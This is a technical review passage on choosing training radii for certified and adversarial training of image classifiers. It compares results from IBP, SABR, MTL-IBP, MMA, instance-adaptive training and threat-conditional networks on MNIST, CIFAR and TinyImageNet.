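Gowal and colleagues note that the training radius doesn't have to equal the test radius, and that larger training radii generalise better. On MNIST, they trained networks at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and tested each one at radii from 0 to 0.45. The table gives the training radius with the lowest certified error for each certified radius. Certified error is the share of test images without a proof, and all errors are percentages. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, they used only one training radius for each certified radius.

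| Dataset | Certified radius | Training radius | Clean error | Error under PGD | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.06 | 2.11 | 2.23 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.66 | 3.90 | 4.48 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.66 | 6.12 | 8.05 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.66 | 10.34 | 14.88 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.011 | 14.82 | 32.46 | 37.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 2.2/255 | 29.84 | 45.09 | 49.98 |
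| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8.8/255 | 50.51 | 65.23 | 67.96 |

The paper's main text gives the same radius for training and certification on SVHN and CIFAR-10, but an appendix on training settings puts the training radius 10% higher. The table follows the appendix because the appendix is more specific. Either way, there is no second training radius to compare with, so these rows don't show whether a larger training radius helps.

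For MNIST, the paper lists only the network with the lowest certified error at each certified radius, which leaves out most of the matched networks. At a certified radius of 0.2, the listed network was trained at 0.4 and had a certified error of 4.48%, so training at 0.2 must have given at least that much error. The network trained at 0.2 in the first row had a clean error of 1.06%, compared with 1.66% for the one trained at 0.4. Doubling the training radius therefore lowered clean accuracy by about 0.6 points and raised certified accuracy by an unknown amount.

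Increasing the training radius isn't always better. At a certified radius of 0.1, the networks trained at 0.3 and 0.4 did no better than the one trained at 0.2. At a certified radius of 0.4, matched training may have done best only because the experiment had no network trained at a larger radius.

An older certified method, which computes its bounds with linear programming, did best with matched training at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Its clean error rose steeply with the training radius, from 1.08% to 3.22% to 13.52%. Certified error is never below clean error, because a misclassified image can't be certified as correct. The network trained at 0.2 therefore had a certified error of at least 3.22% at every radius, which is worse than the 3.01% that matched training achieved at 0.1. IBP could use larger training radii on MNIST because they reduced its clean accuracy much less.

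When Gowal and colleagues tested PGD training against attacks, it did best at the same training radii as IBP, even though it computes no bounds. Tighter bounds therefore can't be the only reason larger radii help. For adversarial training, one suspicion was that a larger radius only makes up for a weak training attack. IBP doesn't have that problem, because the worst loss in its final box is never lower than the true worst loss. If training only had to match the harm done at test time, IBP would need a smaller training radius. Less overfitting is a more plausible common cause, though the experiment didn't test this.

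### How a larger radius tightens the bounds

In the small example, the weights on x₁ cancel in the margin, but IBP adds them up. A network that sets h₁ = 2x₂ and ignores h₂ would give the same scores near this input, and IBP would then find the true lowest margin of 0.1. As long as no ReLU switches on or off inside the box, the lowest margin that IBP finds is

m − εr

where m is the margin at the centre and r adds up the absolute weights along every path from an input to the output. The original network has r = 4 and the simpler one has r = 2. The difference between their lowest margins is 2ε, so a larger training radius favours the simpler network more strongly. It also favours small weights, because a path only improves the lowest margin if it adds more to m than it takes away through εr.

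Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure this effect as tightness, the half-width of the smallest box that contains all the true outputs divided by the half-width from IBP. In the example it is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. For a network of linear layers with weight matrices W₁ to W_L, the two half-widths are

|W_L ⋯ W₁| ε and |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε

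The first multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so opposite signs can cancel, while the second takes absolute values first, which prevents this. With random initial weights, tightness falls polynomially with network width and exponentially with depth. IBP training then increases tightness.

Tight bounds restrict what the network can compute. They are exact only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. Mao and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a two-layer linear network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights can have freely chosen signs for only 2d − 1 of the d² entries in its overall matrix. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 out of 100. They attribute the loss of clean accuracy to this restriction.

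Their experiments on ReLU networks agree with the theory. IBP training made the bounds almost exact. Training without IBP barely changed the bounds' tightness, and it gave higher clean accuracy but less robustness. Tightness depended more on the size of the box that training sends through the network than on the radius the network was meant to resist. A larger training radius should therefore tighten the bounds even when the certified radius stays the same.

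Gowal and colleagues found a similar pattern. They computed certified error twice, once with IBP alone and once with an exact solver that had a time limit for each image. The gap between the two roughly indicates how loose the IBP bounds are.

| Network | Certified radius | Certified error, IBP alone (%) | Certified error, solver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained at 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.92 | 2.23 |
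| MNIST, trained at 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.53 | 4.48 |
| CIFAR-10, trained at 2.2/255 | 2/255 | 55.88 | 49.98 |
| CIFAR-10, trained at 8.8/255 | 8/255 | 68.44 | 67.96 |

On both datasets, the gap is much smaller for the network with the larger training radius, even though its test boxes are larger. The best training radius may therefore depend on the verifier. If only IBP is fast enough to check the network, tight bounds are valuable and a larger radius makes sense. A stronger verifier can verify some of what IBP misses, so there is less reason to give up clean accuracy for tighter bounds.

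### Losses that mix an attack with a bound

Mao and colleagues also found that tight bounds aren't generally necessary for robustness, and that methods with smaller boxes perform better even though their bounds are looser. Two current methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, use this finding by combining IBP with a PGD attack.

SABR first runs an attack to find a damaging point in the ball. It then sends a small box around that point through the network, with a half-width of τε. If τ is 0.1 and the radius is 8/255, the half-width is only 0.8/255. MTL-IBP keeps the full box but gives it less weight:

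α · (worst loss in the final box) + (1 − α) · (loss under attack)

Neither loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee robustness. A verifier produces the certificates after training.

A single training radius no longer describes the newer methods. MTL-IBP uses one radius for the bound and another for the attack, and the attack radius can exceed the certified one to give the attack loss more influence. SABR has a box size in addition to its radius. These methods keep the option of a larger radius but rely on the bound much less than plain IBP does. This looks sensible because IBP overestimates the worst-case loss, and a small box or a low α brings the training loss closer to the true value.

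### Tuning all the settings together

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to the usual practice of comparing these methods by one network each, because one network may have been tuned for clean accuracy and another for certified accuracy. They instead look for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks for which no other network of that method is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one.

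The researchers compared plain IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP, which uses tighter bounds early in training. For each method, they ran three automated searches of 100 trials each. The searches varied the learning rate, the training schedule, the weights of the different losses and the size of the attack. They also varied the training radius between 1 and 2 times the certified radius. A fast verifier guided the searches, and a much stronger one then checked the best networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

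The next table compares some of the networks they found with results from CTBench, an earlier benchmark that tuned each method mainly for certified accuracy. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset and certified radius | Method | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
| | SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 |
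| | MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| | SABR | 52.7 / 35.3 | 56.1 / 34.3 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.8 / 19.8 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| | SABR | 30.6 / 21.0 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| | MTL-IBP | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

On TinyImageNet, CTBench reported MTL-IBP more than five points ahead of SABR in both clean and certified accuracy. After the new search, SABR has higher clean accuracy, though MTL-IBP still has higher certified accuracy. The earlier gap came mostly from differences in how well the methods were tuned.

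At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, plain IBP still certifies about as many images as the newest methods, although MTL-IBP has higher clean accuracy. Certified accuracy at this radius has risen slowly since 2018, when Gowal and colleagues certified 32.0%. At 2/255, the best certified accuracy has risen from 50.0% in their experiments to 64.5%.

#### What the search found about the training radius

Kaulen and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in accuracy each setting accounted for. With plain IBP, the training radius was among the most influential settings on TinyImageNet and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and larger values gave higher certified accuracy. With SABR, training above the certified radius strongly affected the balance between clean and certified accuracy on every benchmark. For MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, the best settings differed from earlier ones mainly in using scaled radii and a smaller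 α, which puts less weight on the bound.

This makes experiments at one fixed setting hard to interpret. Suppose a network trained at 1.2 times the certified radius has higher certified accuracy and lower clean accuracy than a matched one. Raising α could have the same effect, so the result doesn't show that the larger radius is better. A fair test would run the whole search twice, once with the factor fixed at 1 and once with it free, and compare the two fronts.

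The study's closest experiment keeps the published MTL-IBP settings for CIFAR-10 and varies only α, over 20 values. The full search found some better combinations of clean and certified accuracy than this sweep at 2/255, but was only about as good at 8/255. Settings other than α therefore seem to matter at the smaller radius, though the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the training radius. The search also included no factors below 1, so it provides no evidence about training below the certified radius.

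Small differences in the table mean little. Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test images, as is usual in the field, which favours networks that happen to do well on those images. When they retrained the selected settings with three random seeds, the standard deviation was as high as half a point. They also repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held out for validation, and the resulting fronts were almost always worse. Having fewer training images may explain some of that drop, but they conclude that earlier papers had substantially overestimated performance.

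For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a search of this kind took about 237 hours of training and another 1,311 of verification. Limiting the verifier to 100 seconds per image cut verification to 208 hours without changing which networks were on the front, whereas running fewer trials made the fronts noticeably worse. When computing time is limited, it is therefore better to cut verification time first and keep enough trials to vary the training radius together with the weight on the bound.

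## Can one model be trained for many test levels at once?

One model can do fairly well at several attack levels, but under strong attacks it usually loses accuracy at the largest one. Some methods give each training image its own radius, and others draw the radius at random from a range. The newest method also gives the network the attack level as an extra input, which helps only if someone knows the level. All of these methods still need a setting, such as a cap or a range, that works much like a training radius.

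Training with a single radius is a compromise because the attacker may choose a test level other than 8/255, and because images differ in how much change they can withstand. A sharp picture of a truck, for example, can withstand a larger change than a blurred picture of a bird. In *MMA Training* (2018), Ding, Sharma and colleagues call the usual choice of radius arbitrary and argue that using the same radius for every image throughout training is probably not optimal.

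### Training at each image's own margin

Their argument uses the margin of an image, here the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it. Let g(δ) be the highest wrong-class score minus the right-class score after a perturbation δ. The network classifies the image correctly when g(δ) is negative, and the margin is the length of the shortest δ for which g(δ) reaches zero.

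Adversarial training at radius ε finds the largest g in the ball, which we can call ρ, and tries to lower it. If it succeeds, the distance at which g first reaches ρ grows or stays the same. The effect on the margin depends on ε:

- If ε is below the margin, ρ is at most zero. The distance to ρ is then a lower bound on the margin, and training raises that lower bound.
- If ε equals the margin, ρ is zero and training raises the margin itself.
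- If ε is above the margin, ρ is at least zero. The distance to ρ is then an upper bound on the margin, which can rise while the margin falls.

For example, suppose g = δ − 3 in the worst direction, with distances in units of 1/255. The margin is 3, and at a training radius of 8 the largest g is 5. An update that changes g to ⅔(δ − 2) lowers this value from 5 to 4, which counts as progress in training. The upper bound, the distance at which g reaches 5, rises from 8 to 9.5, but the margin falls from 3 to 2. Training at a radius of 2 could also shrink the margin, but not below 2, because the network would still be right everywhere within that radius.

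The theorem assumes that an update lowers the worst g for the image in question. Real updates use whole batches and cross-entropy, so the result holds only approximately. To see whether the problem occurs in practice, Ding and colleagues measured the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images under Euclidean attacks. Training at a fixed radius of 2.5 left 37.8% of the images with margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% for their own method. The fixed radius also pushed some margins beyond 2.5, which was more than necessary, while hardly helping other images.

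Their method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, tries to raise each correctly classified image's margin until it reaches a cap, d_max. It works as follows:

1. Store a small starting radius for every training image.
2. In each batch, set aside the images that the network misclassifies and train on them without perturbation.
3. Attack each of the other images with PGD at its stored radius. If the attack fails, lengthen the perturbation in the same direction until the answer changes, up to a maximum length. If it succeeds, shorten the perturbation to the point where the answer changes.
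4. Store the resulting length as the image's new radius.
5. If this length is below d_max, train on both the perturbed image and the clean one, with twice as much weight on the perturbed image. Otherwise, train only on the clean one.

The clean images in step 5 keep the attack effective. Without them, the loss around each image became so flat that PGD had trouble finding the shortest successful perturbation.

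The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent from *MMA Training*. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all 320 PGD attacks, ten made on the network itself and the rest transferred from 31 other networks. The last column gives the mean accuracy over clean images and eight attack levels from 4/255 to 32/255.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Average |
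|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 85.1 | 67.7 | 46.5 | 26.6 | 12.3 | 1.6 | 27.3 |
| PGD at 16/255 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 33.6 | 22.7 | 7.0 | 28.3 |
| PGD, raised gradually to 24/255 | 58.4 | 49.1 | 41.1 | 32.1 | 23.8 | 9.7 | 26.5 |
| MMA, cap 12/255 | 88.6 | 68.0 | 43.4 | 24.1 | 11.5 | 1.4 | 26.9 |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 47.2 | 31.5 | 18.9 | 4.8 | 29.4 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 33.0 | 18.2 | 3.6 | 30.5 |

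MMA with a cap of 32/255 has nearly the same clean accuracy as PGD training at 8/255. It is clearly more accurate against attacks of 12/255 and 16/255, but three points less accurate at 4/255. Its lead over PGD training at 16/255 comes entirely from clean accuracy, since the average over the eight attack levels is 22.5% for MMA and 23.2% for PGD. Someone who expects mostly strong attacks would still do better training with a large fixed radius.

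The choice of cap matters much less than the choice of a fixed radius. Raising the cap from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points, while PGD training at a constant 24/255 gave about 10% accuracy at every level, the same as guessing. A possible explanation, based on the bounds, is that margins start near zero and a radius of 24/255 is above nearly all of them. Raising the radius gradually over the first 50 passes prevented the failure, much as starting from robust weights did for Shaeiri and colleagues.

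The TRADES row weakens the case for individual radii. TRADES uses one fixed radius, yet it beats MMA at 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255 and has the higher average. Ding and colleagues point out that the two methods change different parts of training and could be combined. They also compared MMA with majority votes among networks trained at different fixed radii, which averaged 28.1% and 29.5%. Such a vote takes several times as much computation, and attacks on groups of networks may be too weak to measure their true robustness.

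### Raising and lowering the radius

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) uses a simpler rule. The method keeps a radius for each image and, once per pass, attacks the image at a slightly larger radius. If the network still classifies the image correctly, the larger value becomes the target for the new radius. If not, the method attacks at the current radius, and the target is the current value if the network classifies the image correctly and a slightly smaller one if it doesn't.

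The new radius is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the target. On CIFAR-10 the targets are 1.9 apart on the 0–255 scale, so the radius moves by at most 0.19 per pass. Training begins with a few passes at a fixed radius of 8/255, because an untrained network fails nearly every attack and the radii would otherwise shrink immediately.

The average radius settled near 11/255, above the test level of 8/255, which the rule doesn't use. The rule raises each radius for as long as the network resists the attack on that training image. Many radii ended far above 8/255, and others ended below it. Networks also resist attacks better on training images than on new ones, which probably pushes the average up. The average reflects how large a radius the network could resist on the training images, so it isn't evidence that a uniform radius of 11/255 would work better than 8/255.

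The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack at 8/255, in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Fixed radius of 8/255 | Adaptive | Adaptive, no fixed-radius start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.2 / 42.4 | 87.3 / 41.2 | 89.6 / 38.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 86.9 / 44.8 | 91.3 / 46.5 | 92.6 / 41.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.1 / 19.9 | 63.9 / 17.1 | 68.3 / 13.3 |
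| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 59.6 / 25.5 | 68.8 / 24.4 | 75.5 / 13.7 |

With the fixed-radius start, clean accuracy rises by 4 to 9 points and adversarial accuracy changes by between −2.8 and +1.7 points. (Another table in the same paper gives the WideResNet's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 90.7% instead of 91.3%.) A smaller fixed radius would also raise clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained comparison networks at every radius from 1/255 to 8/255. The adaptive networks had a better combination of clean and adversarial accuracy than any of these. But the adaptive WideResNet did worse against transferred attacks on CIFAR-10, with 58.2% accuracy compared with 62.8% for the fixed-radius one.

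The only baseline on ImageNet was training with a fixed radius of 16/255. For a ResNet-50, the method raised clean accuracy from 51.0% to 62.7% and accuracy at 8/255 from 49.1% to 54.6%, but lowered accuracy at 16/255 from 35.8% to 22.7%. A fixed radius between 8/255 and 16/255 might have given a similar trade-off, so these results are weak evidence about the value of individual radii.

Balaji and colleagues attribute the gains to some images having pictures of another class within a ball of 8/255, such as a deer close to a bird. This is hard to reconcile with the class separation distance on CIFAR-10, which at 54/255 is wide enough to keep balls of 8/255 well apart. Their examples are perturbed images that look like another class, not photographs from the dataset. Some training images may still be too hard for the network to classify robustly at 8/255, which would be sufficient reason to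 use a smaller radius for them.

*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses a separate radius for each image. It ranks the images in each batch by the network's confidence and sets each image's radius according to its rank.

### Drawing the radius from a range

Drawing the training radius at random takes less bookkeeping. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, tried this with an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Compared with training at a fixed 8/255, random radii raised clean accuracy from 84.1% to 87.6% but lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 43.1% to 39.2%. The results were close to those from training at a fixed 4/255, with accuracy slightly lower at the small test levels and 2.6 points higher at 8/255.

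An ordinary network has to use the same weights for clean and heavily attacked images. Hou and Liu's main method, the Threat Conditional Network (TCN), lets part of the computation depend on the attack level. Someone supplies the level ε along with the image, and the network converts it into a list of sines and cosines at random frequencies. A small additional network turns the list into two numbers for each feature channel, Γ(ε) and B(ε), which rescale and shift that channel's output F:

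(1 + Γ(ε)) · F + B(ε)

The rest of the network is the same at every level. In the first layer, the reported Γ falls from 0.032 for clean images to about zero at 8/255, so the features shrink by roughly 3%. The additional parts increase the parameter count by 4.6% and the computation by about 0.1%.

Adjustable robust networks predate Hou and Liu's work. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020) trained a network with a control setting as an input, so that a user could trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy without retraining. *Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off* (2023) describes that setting as a weight on the two goals. Hou and Liu use the attack level as the setting instead.

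TCN's main experiments train at only five levels (0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255), although its title refers to a continuum. Training uses clean images with probability M/(M + 4), where M is a parameter, and each of the four attack levels with probability 1/(M + 4). With M = 1, each level has a probability of 1/5. With M = 3, clean images have a probability of 3/7 and each attack level 1/7.

The next table compares the CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) of a ResNet-18 under a 20-step PGD attack. The first row shows results from five separate networks, each trained at the level in its column.

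| Network | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 95.1 | 86.8 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 43.1 |
| One ordinary network, random radii | 87.6 | 83.8 | 78.6 | 67.0 | 39.2 |
| TCN, M = 1 | 92.1 | 86.4 | 80.4 | 66.7 | 43.5 |
| TCN, M = 3 | 93.9 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 66.4 | 45.2 |
| TCN, M = 3, input always 8/255 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 79.6 | 69.8 | 45.2 |

With equal sampling, TCN either beats the separate networks or comes within half a point of them at every attack level, but it loses 3.0 points on clean images. Training more on clean images reduces that loss to 1.2 points. On this evidence, one network with 11.7 million parameters could replace five with 55.9 million in total.

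### What happens at the largest level?

The comparison looks much worse for TCN under AutoAttack and on other datasets. The next table gives accuracies at 8/255, in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Attack | Trained only at 8/255 | TCN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 43.1 | 45.2 | +2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 31.3 | 25.3 | −6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | PGD | 45.1 | 46.6 | +1.5 |
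| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | AutoAttack | 37.5 | 24.5 | −13.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD | 20.1 | 20.3 | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | PGD | 23.0 | 22.2 | −0.7 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | PGD | 36.8 | 34.0 | −2.8 |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet | PGD | 39.6 | 21.8 | −17.8 |

Hou and Liu write that TCN matches or surpasses the best separately trained network at every level under all three of their attacks, but this does not hold in their AutoAttack results. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowers TCN's accuracy by 22 points and the separately trained network's by fewer than 8. PGD evidently misses many of TCN's errors, so the gains measured with PGD are doubtful.

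The CIFAR-100 result for ResNet-18 is also uncertain because TCN's accuracy at 8/255 differs between experiments. It is 20.3% in the main results, above the separate network's 20.1%, but between 17.6% and 18.2% in the experiment that varies M.

The separate networks are also not very strong baselines. On CIFAR-10, the one trained at 8/255 has 43.1% adversarial accuracy. De Jorge and colleagues reached 48.1% with N-FGSM under a 50-step attack, though their clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower. A better-tuned matched network might therefore beat TCN at 8/255 even under PGD.

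One plausible cause of the loss is that TCN trains less often at the largest level. With M = 3 and 200 passes through the data, it trains on each image at 8/255 about 29 times on average, compared with 200 times for a network trained only at that level. Longer training might help, but it would reduce the training time saved by using one network instead of five. Another possible cause is that scaling and shifting the channels can't reproduce all the differences between separately trained networks.

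The same pattern appears outside images. Hou and Liu trained text classifiers against an attack that replaces words with similar ones. At the loosest limit on the replacements, TCN had 19.8% accuracy and the classifier trained at that limit had 23.3%.

### Does the network need to know the attack level?

Most of TCN's advantage on clean images depends on a correct input. With the input at 0, it correctly classifies 93.9% of clean images but only 11.7% of images attacked at 8/255. With the input at 8/255, it correctly classifies 87.4% of clean images and 45.2% of attacked ones. Getting both 93.9% and 45.2% requires knowing which images an attacker has changed.

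If the level is unknown, the safest choice is to leave the input at 8/255. Under PGD, the model with this setting still beats the network trained only at 8/255 by 2 to 4 points at all five levels. AutoAttack results for this setting at the smaller levels would show how much of that advantage is real.

The best fixed input depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that a share s of images face an attack at 8/255 and the rest are clean. Changing the input from 8/255 to 0 gains 6.4 points on the clean images and loses 33.5 on the attacked ones, so it raises overall accuracy only if

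6.4(1 − s) > 33.5s

which means that fewer than about 16% of images are attacked. (This is an original calculation from the PGD figures.)

Giving TCN the correct test level doesn't always produce the highest accuracy. At a test level of 4/255, an input of 8/255 gives 69.8% and an input of 4/255 gives 66.4%, so TCN hasn't learned the best response to each level. The fixed-radius results were similar, in that training somewhat above the test level raised adversarial accuracy, although here only the input changes.

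Hou and Liu leave estimating the level to future work and suggest using Bayesian inference or a detector for attacked images. An attacker who knows about the detector could try to fool it too, for instance by making a strong attack look like a clean image. A fair test would attack the detector and the classifier together.

### The range is a setting too

A range of training levels brings back the question of matching in a new form. Let P be the distribution of training levels. An ordinary network that trains on random radii minimises

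E over ε ~ P of R_adv,ε(f)

where R_adv,ε is the adversarial risk at level ε. If the test levels have a distribution Q, the earlier argument for matching carries over: under the same ideal conditions, no P gives a lower expected loss than P = Q, though in practice the best P may differ.

A network that receives the level as an input could in principle minimise the loss at each level separately, so the probabilities in P would not matter as long as P includes every test level. In Hou and Liu's experiments, however, the probabilities did matter. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, raising the share of clean training images from 20% to 50% increased clean accuracy from 94.2% to 94.9% and lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 48.3% to 43.7%. Lowering a fixed training radius has a similar effect. The ResNet-18's accuracy at 8/255 showed no such trend and stayed between 43.5% and 45.2%.

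Their main CIFAR-10 results use M = 3 for the ResNet-18 and M = 2 for the WideResNet, so the best weights seem to depend on the network. If they chose M on the test images, these results are slightly too favourable.

Hou and Liu also test TCN at levels it never trained on, giving it the next higher training level as input. At 5/255, 6/255 and 7/255, TCN gets 64.0%, 57.6% and 51.4% under PGD, about 3 to 4 points more than the network trained at 8/255. These levels all lie inside the training range, so the results show that TCN can fill gaps between training levels, but not how it would do above the range, at 12/255 for example. Extending the range to 16/255 might help there, but with the same number of passes, each of the smaller levels would get less training.
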